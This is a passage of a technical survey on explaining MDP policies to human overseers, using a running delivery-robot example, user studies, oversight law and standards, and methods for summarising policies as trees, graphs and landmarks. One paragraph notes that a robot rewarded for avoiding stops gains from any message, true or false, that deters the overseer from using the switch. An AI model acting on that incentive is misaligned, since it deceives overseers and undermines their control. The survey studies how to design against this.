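The study is small and some of its statistics are unreliable. Of six measures of safe driving, which included collisions and speeding, only the road-edge count differed significantly. The emotion scores contradict the paper's description of them. It says a higher score means a better mood, but reports the higher mean, 15.57, for the group it describes as feeling worst and 11.75 for the group feeling best. It also reports p < 0.001 for this effect, although its test statistic corresponds to about 0.02. The participants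 were all under 30 and shared control with the car second by second. The result is good evidence that a what-explanation alone can do harm in that setting, but much weaker evidence about a manager reading a policy at a desk.

### Drivers and passengers

An overseer who can take control might need different information from someone who can only watch. Nashed and colleagues tested this with 199 people from the United States and Canada. They told one group that they were passengers with no way to influence the car, and the other group that they were drivers who could press a key at any moment to signal that they wanted to take over. Everyone watched eight short clips of simulated motorway driving. After each clip, they read one explanation and rated, on a five-point scale, how it affected their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary.

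The researchers' causal method produced four types of explanation, each citing a different part of the MDP: the current state factors, the rewards, the transition probabilities, or the future states the car might reach. For the delivery robot, a state-factor explanation would be "because the hall is busy", and a future-state explanation would be "because it would probably end up blocked in the hall".

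Drivers' and passengers' ratings differed significantly only for explanations that cited future states (p = 0.0053, where the threshold after correcting for four comparisons was 0.0125). Reward explanations came next, at p = 0.06. The test doesn't show which group valued future-state explanations more, though it would make sense for drivers to care more about what is coming, since only they can act on it. The result deserves some caution because the test pooled several ratings from each person.

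For three of the four types, the study found no reliable difference between people who believed they could intervene and people who believed they couldn't. One reason may be that the drivers only watched clips and faced no consequences for judging badly.

The researchers also asked the drivers whether they would take over after seeing each type of explanation. State-factor explanations led to the fewest requests to take over in every scenario, and reward explanations seemed to lead to the most. A low rate of takeovers is good only if the car was driving well, and an explanation fails if it reassures a driver who should take over. These results alone therefore don't show that state-factor explanations are better.

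### When to explain

The timing of an explanation can determine whether it is useful. The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes another driving experiment, in which a simulated car met situations such as an approaching police vehicle or a swerving car. The simulated car explained its plan before reacting, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation, or asked the driver's permission. Explanations raised trust only when they came before the car acted, although the researchers had expected more information to increase trust.

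If a system that makes hundreds of choices an hour explains them all in advance, people will stop listening. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, by Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, proposes a rule for picking the choices worth justifying. In its search task, drones use an MDP to recommend a route to a human teammate. The drones should justify a recommendation when it differs enough from what the person expects to be worth the interruption.

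The rule uses two measures of surprise. The first, D, is the gap between the total reward that the system predicts for its recommended plan and the total that the person expects from their own plan. The second, T, counts the places that lie on one of the two routes but not the other, with more weight on places close to the person. The value of a justification is then

V = the largest of αD, βT and α′D + β′T

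where the designer tunes the four weights. The system gives a justification only if V is greater than C, the cost of interrupting.

Suppose the delivery robot's overseer believes the hall is quiet and expects the robot to go through it at a cost of 2.8. The robot instead goes round at a cost of 5, so D = 2.2. With α = 1 and an interruption cost of 1, the robot should explain itself. If the hall is quiet and the robot goes through it as expected, both measures are 0 and the robot should keep silent.

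The second measure covers cases that the first misses. If the overseer thinks that people block the hall with probability 0.375, they expect the hall to cost exactly 5, the same as going round. D is then 0 even if they expected the robot to take the hall, and only the difference in route shows that the detour will puzzle them.

The hard part is finding out what the person expects. Luebbers and colleagues assume that people still believe whatever the system last recommended. That is reasonable in a game where the drones are the main source of information, but an overseer who has just walked through the crowded hall already expects the detour and needs no explanation of it.

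To check the rule, they showed ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction videos of a treasure hunt and asked how useful a justification would be at each point where one could appear. On a scale from 1 to 5, justifying on every turn averaged 2.34, justifying on every fourth turn 2.74, and following the rule 4.16. The last two strategies both produced five justifications in 21 turns, so the gain came from choosing when to justify, not just from justifying less often. However, the sample was very small, and the participants watched the game rather than playing it.

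A separate experiment with 91 online players kept this timing and varied the content. Some players saw a comparison of results, such as how many treasures the new and old routes would each yield on average. Others saw the probabilities of finding treasure at different places on the map.

| | Comparison of results | Probabilities on the map | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the recommendation | 83% | 73% | 71% |
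| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

Both are why-explanations, but they suit different overseers. People absorbed the comparison of results quickly and mostly obeyed it, which helped because the drones gave good advice, but it gave them nothing to check. Luebbers and colleagues warn that with a less competent robot the same message would lead people to follow bad advice, and they recommend showing the probabilities when the person is likely to know better than the machine. An overseer whose job is to catch errors is by definition in that position, so the probabilities suit them better, even though they are slower to absorb and less persuasive.

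Halilovic, Krivic and Canal (2024), in *Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation*, make explaining one of the robot's actions, so the planner decides whether to explain in the same way as it decides whether to move. The state includes the person's likely preferences (text or pictures, more or less detail, a short or long explanation, one step or the whole plan), each with a probability. The reward is higher when the explanation matches these preferences. In their example, a library robot is late with a book and explains the delay to the visitor. They haven't tested the idea on users.

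An MDP can naturally be extended to include the decision whether to explain. Suppose that explaining the detour takes c minutes, and that without an explanation the overseer stops the robot with probability p, which wastes 5 minutes. If an explanation always prevents the stop, the robot should explain whenever 5p is greater than c.

The arithmetic also shows that a robot with these rewards gains from any message that stops the overseer from using the switch, whether or not the message is true. Rewarding satisfied preferences, as Halilovic and colleagues do, avoids that incentive, but the preferred message may not be the safest. Drivers in the braking experiment were safest with the message they liked least. Designers would do better to reward correct decisions by the overseer, though these are much harder to measure.

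### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal statement of what an overseer must be able to understand. It applies to high-risk systems, a category that the Act defines by a list of uses and by reference to product safety law, so an office delivery robot may fall outside it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, providers must supply such a system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

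- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

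Article 14 doesn't prescribe any particular kind of explanation. What-explanations help a lot with monitoring and stopping a system. Deciding whether to override an output is harder without reasons, because the overseer has to judge whether the system has missed something. The oversight measures must also be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of its use, so an explanation could be a one-line message in a car or a long report for an approval board.

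These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the obligations for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and in August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

The US Department of Defense sets rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and it must give them feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. These requirements mostly concern what the system is doing and how to stop it, as one would expect when operators have only seconds to act.

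IEEE 7001, a voluntary 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest to starting from the audience. It sets a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators, so a system can score well for one group and badly for another. For users, one of the middle levels requires a way to ask why the system has just done something, and the next requires a way to ask what it would do in a given situation. With an MDP, though, the second question is easier to answer, because it only requires looking up the action in the policy, while the first requires a justification.

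With all of these rules, it is easier to check the system than the person overseeing it. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works or that a system answers questions, but it is harder to tell whether an overseer has understood the answers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight under the AI Act is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough.

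## Summarising a policy as rules, trees and graphs

An overseer who has to approve a policy needs a what-explanation that covers all of it, but few policies are as short as the delivery robot's. Whoever writes the explanation must first choose a vocabulary and then a form, such as a set of rules, a tree, a graph or a list of milestones.

### Choosing the vocabulary

The vocabulary consists of predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a state, such as "the robot is blocked" or "the hall is busy". Each predicate needs a test that a program can run on the state. These tests are easy to write for the delivery robot because its state factors are already meaningful. The collision-avoidance system for drones records angles and distances, so someone who wants the predicate "the other aircraft is on the left" has to decide which angles count as left.

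A vocabulary with too few predicates merges states in which the policy acts differently. Suppose one day in three is busy and the designer leaves out the predicate "busy". The best available description is then "at the depot, the robot takes the hall two times in three", which makes a deterministic policy look random. Adding predicates fixes this, but each new one can double the number of combinations to describe.

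A program can also pick the predicates. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues discuss a method that looks for thresholds at which a system's behaviour changes, but they warn that a predicate such as "sugar high" may then rest on an arbitrary number. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) instead takes conditions from the designer's description of the model. These conditions were meaningful to the designer, but a building manager may still need them explained.

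### Rules that answer a question

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that lets people question a robot's policy in ordinary language. The programmer marks the functions and variables that matter. The system then records which actions the robot takes in which states, and answers questions that fit a template, such as "When do you do X?" or "What do you do when Y is true?"

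For the delivery robot, it would answer "When do you wait?" in four steps:

1. Collect every state in which the robot waits. There are two, blocked in a quiet hall and blocked in a busy one.
2. Write each state as a combination of predicates: "blocked and not busy" and "blocked and busy".
3. Merge combinations that differ in only one predicate, since that predicate makes no difference. This leaves "blocked".
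4. Put the result into a sentence: "I wait when I am blocked."

The third step uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard way to simplify logic circuits. It finds a shortest expression that is true in all the matching states and false in all the others.

The method can also answer "Why didn't you take the hall?" by comparing the current state with states in which the robot does take it. The answer, that the hall is busy today, is still only a what-explanation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add that the answers cover only the immediate choice, not the system's longer-term behaviour and goals.

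Some rules have no short form. If a robot waited whenever an odd number of its 10 sensors were on, the rule would have to list 512 combinations, none of which could be merged. Even moderately long rules can be too long for readers to follow. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) compared text answers from Hayes and Shah's method with the paper's own system, PolicyExplainer, which draws the conditions as a diagram. Ten computer science students used both to question a simulated taxi. Some gave up on the text answers because they were too long, and the lowest rating for how easy the diagrams were to understand was higher than the highest rating for the text.

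The study doesn't show that pictures are better than words, because the visual answers were also shorter. The text listed every condition under which the taxi took an action, whereas PolicyExplainer showed at most the three that covered the most states. A text version with the same limit might have done much better.

PolicyExplainer did help people notice odd behaviour. In one task, a robot could carry two boxes but had learned to carry only one at a time. A user who asked when the robot picked up a box would learn that it did so only when empty-handed, but not what it gained by carrying one at a time.

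### Turning a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree covers all the actions at once. It starts with a test on the state, and each answer leads either to another test or to an action. The reader follows one path from the top to find out what the system does in a given state.

To build a tree, a program starts with the policy's full table of states and actions. If every state has the same action, that action is the whole tree. Otherwise the program picks the predicate that best separates the actions, uses it to divide the table in two, and repeats the process on each part. It usually measures how mixed the actions in a group are by their entropy, which is 0 when all the states have the same action and 1 bit when they are split evenly between two actions.

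The delivery robot's four decision states have the actions hall, round, wait and wait. Splitting on "busy?" leaves two different actions in each half, so the average entropy is 1 bit. Splitting on "blocked?" puts both waits in one half, with entropy 0, and leaves hall and round in the other, for an average of 0.5. The program therefore tests "blocked?" first:

- Is the robot blocked? If yes, wait.
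- If no, is the hall busy? If yes, go round. If no, go through the hall.

This tree has five nodes (two tests and three actions) and reproduces the policy exactly. No smaller tree could do so, because the policy uses three different actions and a single test can separate only two.

Choosing the best split at each step doesn't guarantee the smallest tree. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, as Kinská and colleagues note, so no known method does it quickly for every large policy. Trees still tend to be easier to read than the binary decision diagrams that Boniol and colleagues used to compress the collision-avoidance tables. Those diagrams break numbers into bits and must test the variables in the same order on every path.

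### Leaving out states that don't matter

A tree can be smaller if it doesn't have to match the policy in every state. For instance, the delivery robot's policy never sends it into a busy hall, so it never gets blocked in one. Whoever builds the tree can treat being blocked in a busy hall as a "don't care" state and let the tree give any action there.

Kinská and colleagues' tool, which is also called dtControl2+ε, removes four kinds of such states before it builds a tree:

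- states that the system cannot reach under the policy
- states in which every available action is equally good, including those with only one action
- states from which even the worst choices would barely change the result
- states from which every route leads to the same later state at the same cost

Their example is a robot on a hillside grid that must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, but slides south 10% of the time. An earlier version of the tool needed 33 nodes to describe the best policy in every state. Leaving out irrelevant states cut this to 21 without affecting the robot's chance of success. When they allowed that chance to fall by up to 0.001, five nodes were enough to describe a policy that goes up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down.

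The allowed loss is the ε in the tool's name. The tool tries removing tests from the tree, calculates how each removal would change the expected result, and keeps only trees whose loss stays within the limit. If a tree gives an action that isn't available in some state, the system picks one of the available actions at random.

The tool was tested on 38 problems, most with 40,000 to 500,000 states. With no loss allowed, it produced trees of at most 15 nodes for 15 problems. With a loss of 0.01 allowed, it did so for 30 problems, 18 of which needed only a single node. For a model of processes competing for a shared resource, the older tool produced a tree of 171,373 nodes, which the new tool reduced to one.

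Such a large reduction can mean that the original tree contained many choices that made no difference to the objective. But it also depends on what the objective leaves out. If the delivery robot's designer had asked only for eventual delivery, which every possible policy achieves, every state would be a "don't care" state. The summary would then be empty, even for a robot that pushed through crowds.

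A small loss can hide a large change in behaviour too. Suppose the delivery robot's designer allows a loss of 0.2 and removes the "blocked?" test, which leaves "go round if the hall is busy, otherwise go through it". Neither action is available to a blocked robot, so it chooses at random between waiting and pushing through. The value V of being blocked is now

V = 0.5 × (−4 + 0.5 × V) + 0.5 × (−11)

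which gives V = −10 instead of −8. On a quiet trip the expected total is −2 + 0.1 × (−10) = −3, only 0.2 worse than before. But a blocked robot now ends up pushing through people two times in three, whereas the original policy never does it.

Unreachable states also matter to an overseer who can override the system. If they send the robot through a busy hall to deliver an urgent parcel, they may put it in the state that the builder left out. A description for such an overseer should cover the states that an override could lead to, even if the policy avoids them.

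A tree with some loss is a new policy. It describes the robot's behaviour perfectly if the robot runs the tree. If the robot keeps running the original table, the limit on the loss doesn't show how often the tree and the table give the same action, so someone has to measure that separately.

### Searching for a policy that fits a small tree

The methods so far start from a finished policy. Another approach is to limit the tree's size first and then search for the best policy that fits. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a slippery maze. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that represents it has a depth of 4, meaning up to four tests in a row. A slightly worse policy takes 13.3 steps on average and fits into a tree of depth 2.

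When several policies are equally good, using a small tree need not reduce performance. In one experiment, a standard solver returned an optimal policy that no tree of depth 5 could represent, although a tree of depth 2 could represent another optimal policy. The complexity of a tree therefore depends partly on which optimal policy the solver happens to return.

The program dtPaynt searches families of trees. For each family, it calculates the best result that a less restricted policy could achieve. If that result is no better than the best tree found so far, it discards the family. Otherwise it checks whether a tree in the family can represent that policy, and if none can, it splits the family into smaller ones and continues.

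In a model with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues used dtPaynt to shrink an existing tree from 236 tests to 22, with a loss of less than 1%. But the search gets much harder as the trees get deeper. For one maze that needed a depth of more than 8, the best tree dtPaynt found achieved only 76% of the possible improvement over acting at random. Kinská and colleagues found that dtPaynt solved only 15 of their 38 problems within 20 minutes, while their own tool solved all but one.

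Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, explain that searching directly for a small tree can beat training one to imitate a complex policy, because the imitation may use its few tests on parts of the state space that hardly affect the reward. Their method alternates between calculating the value of the current tree and finding a better tree for those values, giving more weight to states the system visits often. An earlier exact method, OMDT, put the whole problem into one optimisation and was practical for only about 1,000 to 10,000 states. SPOT avoids this by splitting the work into steps that several processors can share.

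Expected visits are also useful for fitting a tree to a finished policy. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) does this for a policy that decides when an overloaded language-model service should lower the quality of its answers, so that engineers can implement each path as a simple rule. For each state, it multiplies the expected visits by the loss from following the tree's action. Written with rewards, the total is

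loss = Σ λ(s) [Q(s, best action) − Q(s, tree's action)]

Suppose a tree made the delivery robot push through whenever it was blocked. On a quiet trip, the formula gives a loss of 0.2 × (−8 + 11) = 0.6. The true loss is 0.3, because the 0.2 includes repeated visits to the blocked state by a robot that waits, and a robot that pushes through is never blocked twice. The researchers also run the tree in simulation to estimate its actual loss, which avoids this kind of error.

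### Policies with memory

A system that cannot fully observe its state may have to remember what it has seen. If the delivery robot couldn't tell a quiet hall from a busy one, it might remember whether people blocked it on its last trip. Its choice at the depot would then depend on that memory, so a single tree over its current observations could not represent its policy.

*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses decision trees to represent policies with a limited number of memory settings. Each setting has two trees, one for choosing an action and one for deciding when to switch to another setting. In the paper's maze example, a mouse can see only the walls around it, so some cells look identical. The mouse first goes left at a certain pattern of walls, but after it has seen a particular landmark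 it goes right at the same pattern, because its memory setting has changed.

The trees represent the policy exactly. On one set of problems, the trees for switching memory were on average 13.5 times smaller than the original tables, and the trees for choosing actions were 1.7 times smaller. The switching tables can shrink more because each entry depends on two observations, the one before the action and the one after it.

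Smaller trees didn't always make the behaviour obvious. In a model of a rover that has to refuel on its way across a grid, the trees gave a sequence of moves: south, east, north to the wall, west to the wall. The researchers had to work out that the rover was going in circles until it reached the second fuel station. For a policy that diagnoses and treats heart disease, the first tree was fairly clear because it began with an electrocardiogram and recommended an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. Later trees chose between treatments at random, and the researchers concluded that a doctor would still need to interpret them.

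### Policy graphs

A tree gives the action in each state but doesn't show where the action leads. A policy graph adds this by grouping similar states into nodes and drawing arrows between them, each labelled with a probability. The delivery robot's graph has a node for the finished delivery and three others:

| Node | Action | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Depot, hall quiet | Through the hall | Delivered 0.9, blocked 0.1 |
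| Depot, hall busy | Go round | Delivered 1 |
| Blocked | Wait | Delivered 0.5, blocked 0.5 |

An overseer can see the loop at the blocked node and calculate how often it will cause a long delay. The chance of getting blocked on a quiet day and then failing twice is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is the one trip in forty that takes at least 8 minutes.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build such graphs automatically from a policy, its state values and a record of observed transitions. Their program first groups the states by action. It then looks for features that make a large difference to the value within a group, and splits the group on the most important one. For a yes-or-no feature, the importance is

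I = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are their shares of the group. The program stops when the size of I is below a chosen limit for every feature in every group.

For the blocked robot, "busy" has an importance of 0, since being blocked is worth −8 in either hall. If each wait in a busy hall worked only 40% of the time, being blocked there would be worth −10, and waiting would still be better than pushing through. With equal numbers of both states in the record, the importance of "busy" would then be (−8 + 10) × 0.5 = 1. With a limit below 1, the program would make two nodes. With a higher limit, it would keep a single node, and the graph would show waiting as working 45% of the time, which is wrong for both halls.

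This kind of averaging is the main source of error in larger graphs. Topin and Veloso assume that the next node depends only on the current one, even though states within a node can lead to different nodes. They report that this approximation works well on a family of test problems. Grouping by value can also hide differences that an overseer might care about. A 5-minute trip with no disturbance and a 3-minute trip with 2 points of disturbance have the same value, so the graph could merge them if both started with the same action.

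The program's running time grows in proportion to the number of recorded transitions and the square of the number of features. It doesn't have to list every possible state, but it can't describe behaviour that wasn't recorded.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues build their graphs from observed behaviour alone, by counting how often a system takes each action in each group of states and where it goes next. Someone then proposes goals, and the program calculates how likely the system is to achieve each goal from each node. These intention-aware graphs can show what the system is trying to do, how it will probably do it, and how an action helps or hinders its goals.

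Suppose an observer proposes that the delivery robot's goal is to deliver within 2 minutes. The robot succeeds with probability 0.9 from the quiet depot but 0 from the busy depot, because its detour takes 5 minutes. The goal therefore fits the robot's behaviour on quiet days but doesn't explain the detour, so the observer has reason to propose another goal or change the predicates.

The researchers measure both how interpretable and how reliable these explanations are, and they expect the two to conflict. A setting called commitment controls the balance between them. If the observer credits the robot with a goal only when success is very likely, the claims will be more reliable, but more of the robot's behaviour will have no stated purpose.

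### Milestones on the way to the goal

For a long task, even a graph may be too detailed for a first look. *TLdR*, by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, summarises policies for stochastic shortest path problems by their landmarks, which are facts that must become true on every route to the goal. In its example, an assistant plans a trip to catch a flight. The full policy has branches for delays and other surprises, but the summary lists only the places to reach, in order: the station, the airport shuttle, the airport, the gate and the plane.

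Landmarks of the task can differ from landmarks of the policy. Boarding the plane is a landmark of the task because nobody can catch the flight without it. Taking a taxi may be a landmark of one policy if all that policy's routes include a taxi, even though a traveller could reach the airport by train. Policy landmarks therefore reveal more about the system's choices.

To find these landmarks, the program turns the policy into a simpler planning problem without probabilities. Each state that the policy can reach becomes one action, which requires the facts of that state and makes true every new fact that could follow. Once a fact is true, it stays true. The simplified problem allows every route that the real policy could take and some it couldn't. Any fact that all these routes require must therefore be a real landmark, but the program can miss others. A more detailed version finds all the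 landmarks but makes the planning problem larger.

On standard test problems, the summaries were far shorter than the policies. In one set of driving problems, the policies reached 3,973 states on average and had about six landmarks each, not counting the start and the goal. The tasks had no landmarks beyond those two. In a set of block-stacking problems, the policies reached 105 states and had 8.8 landmarks on average, and the tasks had 5.2.

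The researchers also tested whether people naturally think in landmarks. They described a policy for a travel or delivery task to 60 people and asked each to choose four of 13 facts for a summary. After they excluded people who had misunderstood the policy, 41 remained, and 125 of their 164 choices (76%) were landmarks. Only five or six of the 13 facts were landmarks, so random choices would have given about 42%. This is good evidence that people find landmarks natural as subgoals, but the study didn't test whether reading landmarks helps anyone predict or judge a policy.

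Landmarks work poorly for the delivery robot. On a quiet day, "blocked" isn't a landmark because 90% of trips avoid it, so the only landmark is the delivery. The summary would be the same for a robot that pushed through people whenever it was blocked. But if a task involves almost no chance, nearly every state on the route is a landmark, and the list is hardly shorter than the plan. For such tasks, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend starting with the task's landmarks and adding the policy's when the user wants more detail.

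### Choosing a form

A builder can combine these forms. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting a user pick two milestones and then finding the landmarks between them. The same user could switch to a tree or a policy graph for a stage that looks risky. Which form to use depends on what the overseer has to decide and which omissions they can tolerate.

| Form | How it grows | What it leaves out | When to prefer it |
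|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for a query | With the number of separate conditions for an action, which can double with each predicate | The other actions and the later consequences | The overseer has one specific question |
| Decision tree | With the complexity of the boundaries between actions, more than with the number of states | Where actions lead and how often each path matters | The overseer has to check the whole policy, or the system can run the tree itself |
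| Policy graph | With the number of groups of similar states and the links between them | Differences between states in the same group | The overseer needs to know what will probably happen next, or whether the system can get stuck |
| Milestones | With the number of facts that all routes share | Most actions, all probabilities and any branch that only some trips take | The task is long, has clear stages and is new to the overseer |

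## Describing a policy by selected situations and expected outcomes

Rules, trees and graphs describe a policy in general terms. An overseer can also learn what a policy does from a few particular situations, or from a forecast of its results.

### Showing the situations where a mistake would cost most

Most of what a robot does is uneventful, so watching it at random is a slow way to learn about it. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, present a program that runs a system in simulation and saves short clips of the most important moments. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and worst action values there:

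I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Choosing between two city streets that lead to the same place in about the same time has low importance, while deciding whether to leave a motorway has high importance because a missed exit causes a long delay.

The program builds its summary in five steps:

1. Run the policy and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.
2. Add the state to the summary if there is room, or if it is more important than the least important state already there, which it then replaces.
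3. Save the states just before and after it as a clip, so that the viewer has some context.
4. Skip a set number of states before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.
5. Stop after a set number of simulations.

The clips can still be repetitive because the most important states often resemble each other. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary if it differs from the others.

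Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pac-Man programs they had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Each summary had five clips taken from 50 simulated games. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two programs at a time and chose the one they would want to play for them. Their odds of choosing the better program were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In the easiest comparison, the opening clips misled people, perhaps because the best program took more risks early on.

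In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips, and the more varied summaries helped further with the hardest pair. People's confidence didn't reliably match their accuracy. In one comparison in the first experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers can't tell what a short summary has left out.

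For the delivery robot, the gap is 3 in the blocked state, 2.2 at the quiet depot and 1.8 at the busy depot, so the program ranks the blocked state first.

This ranking depends on more than the robot's behaviour. If the designer doubles the weight on disturbance, the policy stays the same but the gaps become 9, 1.8 and 4.2, so the busy depot overtakes the quiet one. Bad options that the robot would never choose also affect the measure, a weakness that Amir and Amir acknowledge. If the designer adds a pointless 20-minute route from the depot, the gaps there rise to 17.2 and 15, and the blocked state drops to last place. The clips are still what-explanations, since they only show what the robot does, but the rewards and the unused actions affect which clips the overseer sees.

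### Choosing examples that teach the rest of the policy

The most important situations aren't always the most informative, so Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, look for the examples from which a person could best work out what the system does everywhere else. The right examples depend on how the person reasons. They may reason by imitation, assuming that the system will act as it did in the most similar example, or by inferring goals, working out what rewards the system is pursuing and then what it would do to earn them.

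Suppose the overseer knows everything about the delivery robot's task except the weight on disturbance. If they infer goals, two examples are enough. Waiting when blocked shows that the weight is at least 0.5, and taking the quiet hall shows that it is at most 6.5. Any weight in that range makes the detour the best choice on a busy day, so they can predict it without seeing it. An overseer who imitates would see the robot leave the depot through a quiet hall and probably expect the same on a busy day, so they need to see the detour as well.

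In simulations, Lage and colleagues found that summaries usually worked best when the program that chose the examples and the program that learned from them used the same method of inference. They then asked 147 people to predict a system's actions in nine new situations. In a task that involved choosing drugs from blood-test results, 78% of participants said they had looked for similar examples. Those who saw examples chosen for a learner that imitates predicted 45% of the actions correctly, compared with 33% for those who saw examples chosen for a learner that infers goals and 25% expected from guessing.

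In the other task, moving around a grid of coloured tiles, the type of summary made no difference (38% and 37% correct). However, participants who described inferring a goal got 66% right, while those who described imitating got 27%. These groups had only 20 and 11 people, and participants chose their own approach, so inferring goals may not have caused the higher score.

A program can avoid guessing how people reason by letting them ask for examples. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, built an "AI Teacher" that takes requests but also chooses examples using a model of the learner. It assigns a probability to each policy the learner might think the robot follows. After each example, it lowers the probability of policies that don't fit, and it plans a sequence of examples that should give the learner the most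 accurate understanding of the robot's policy. The learner can also set up any situation and see what the robot would do.

In the study, 24 people learned about three simulated robots, with 25 examples for each. For one robot an algorithm chose all the examples, for another the participant chose them, and for the third the participant could use both methods. Participants then predicted the robot's actions in 20 situations. For a recycling robot, those who used both kinds of example scored 90%, against 68% for those who saw only the algorithm's choices. Each of these groups had only eight people, and the overall effect of the teaching method on understanding of the policy wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.17).

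The combined method also did about as well as letting people choose every example. The study is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm's choices help, but it does suggest that overseers should be able to ask their own questions. For example, an overseer who has seen the policy only on quiet days could ask what it would do on a busy one.

The number of states was a poor guide to how hard a robot's policy was to understand. Many people quickly understood the recycling robot, which had about 80,000 states, but struggled with a navigation robot that had 400. The navigation robot sometimes drove backwards, which they didn't expect.

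### Ranking decisions by their effect on the outcome

Another way to find the decisions that matter is to change them and see what happens. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) adapts a method that programmers use to find bugs. The user picks a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a test that each run either passes or fails. The program runs the system many times and replaces its decisions with the default in a random selection of states. A state ranks highly if runs tend to pass when the system follows its policy there and fail when it takes the default.

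Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, this doesn't require the system's action values. It does depend heavily on the test. Suppose a delivery passes if it takes at most 5 minutes, and the default is whichever action the robot didn't choose:

| Decision | Chance of passing with the policy's action | With the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Go round when the hall is busy | 100% | 70% |
| Take the hall when it is quiet | 95% | 100% |
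| Wait when first blocked | 50% | 100% |

The detour ranks first because it is the only option that helps the robot pass. HIGHLIGHTS, however, ranks it last. Waiting looks like a mistake because the test doesn't account for disturbance.

To check their rankings, Pouget and colleagues kept only the top-ranked decisions and used the default everywhere else. In Pong, keeping the decisions in 21% of the states was enough to recover 90% of the original score. With a random ranking, it took 79%. Ranking states by how often the system visited them also worked poorly. But in six of 23 Atari games, the method never recovered 90% of the score, because the program had missed too many states or had grouped them too crudely.

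A short list of states can also cover most of what a system does. In the game DemonAttack, the top-ranked 20% of states were enough, but the system followed its original policy in 98% of its steps. Pouget and colleagues didn't test whether the rankings help people understand a policy.

*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) replaces the pass-or-fail test with the change in expected reward when the system acts at random. In early tests on 20 small mazes, this measure performed about as well as the original method.

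### Turning the policy into a forecast

Examples show what a system does in particular situations, but an overseer also needs to know how often those situations arise and how they turn out. Forecasting this starts with fixing the policy, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a model with states and transition probabilities but no decisions.

The delivery robot's forecast needs one more number, which is how often the hall is busy. Suppose it is busy on half of all trips. The robot takes the hall only on quiet days, so its chance of being blocked on any trip is

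0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

A blocked robot waits twice on average, which makes 0.1 expected visits per trip and adds 4 minutes to each trip with a blockage. A quiet trip therefore takes 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 minutes on average and a busy one always takes 5, so the overall mean is

0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.7 minutes

If the hall were busy on only one trip in five, the robot would be blocked on 8% of trips and the mean would be 2.9 minutes. Forecasting these outcomes therefore requires knowing how often the hall is busy, as well as the policy.

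Probabilistic model checking automates such calculations. The user writes a question in a formal language, and a program turns it into equations and solves them. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes the language of PRISM, a widely used tool. In simplified form, the user writes P to ask for a probability, R to ask for the expected total of some quantity, and F to mean "eventually".

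| The overseer's question | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the robot to get blocked? | P=? [F blocked] | 0.05 |
| How likely is it to deliver within two decisions? | P=? [F≤2 delivered] | 0.975 |
| How long does a trip take on average? | R(minutes)=? [F delivered] | 3.7 |
| How often is it in the blocked state per trip? | R(blocked visits)=? [F delivered] | 0.1 |

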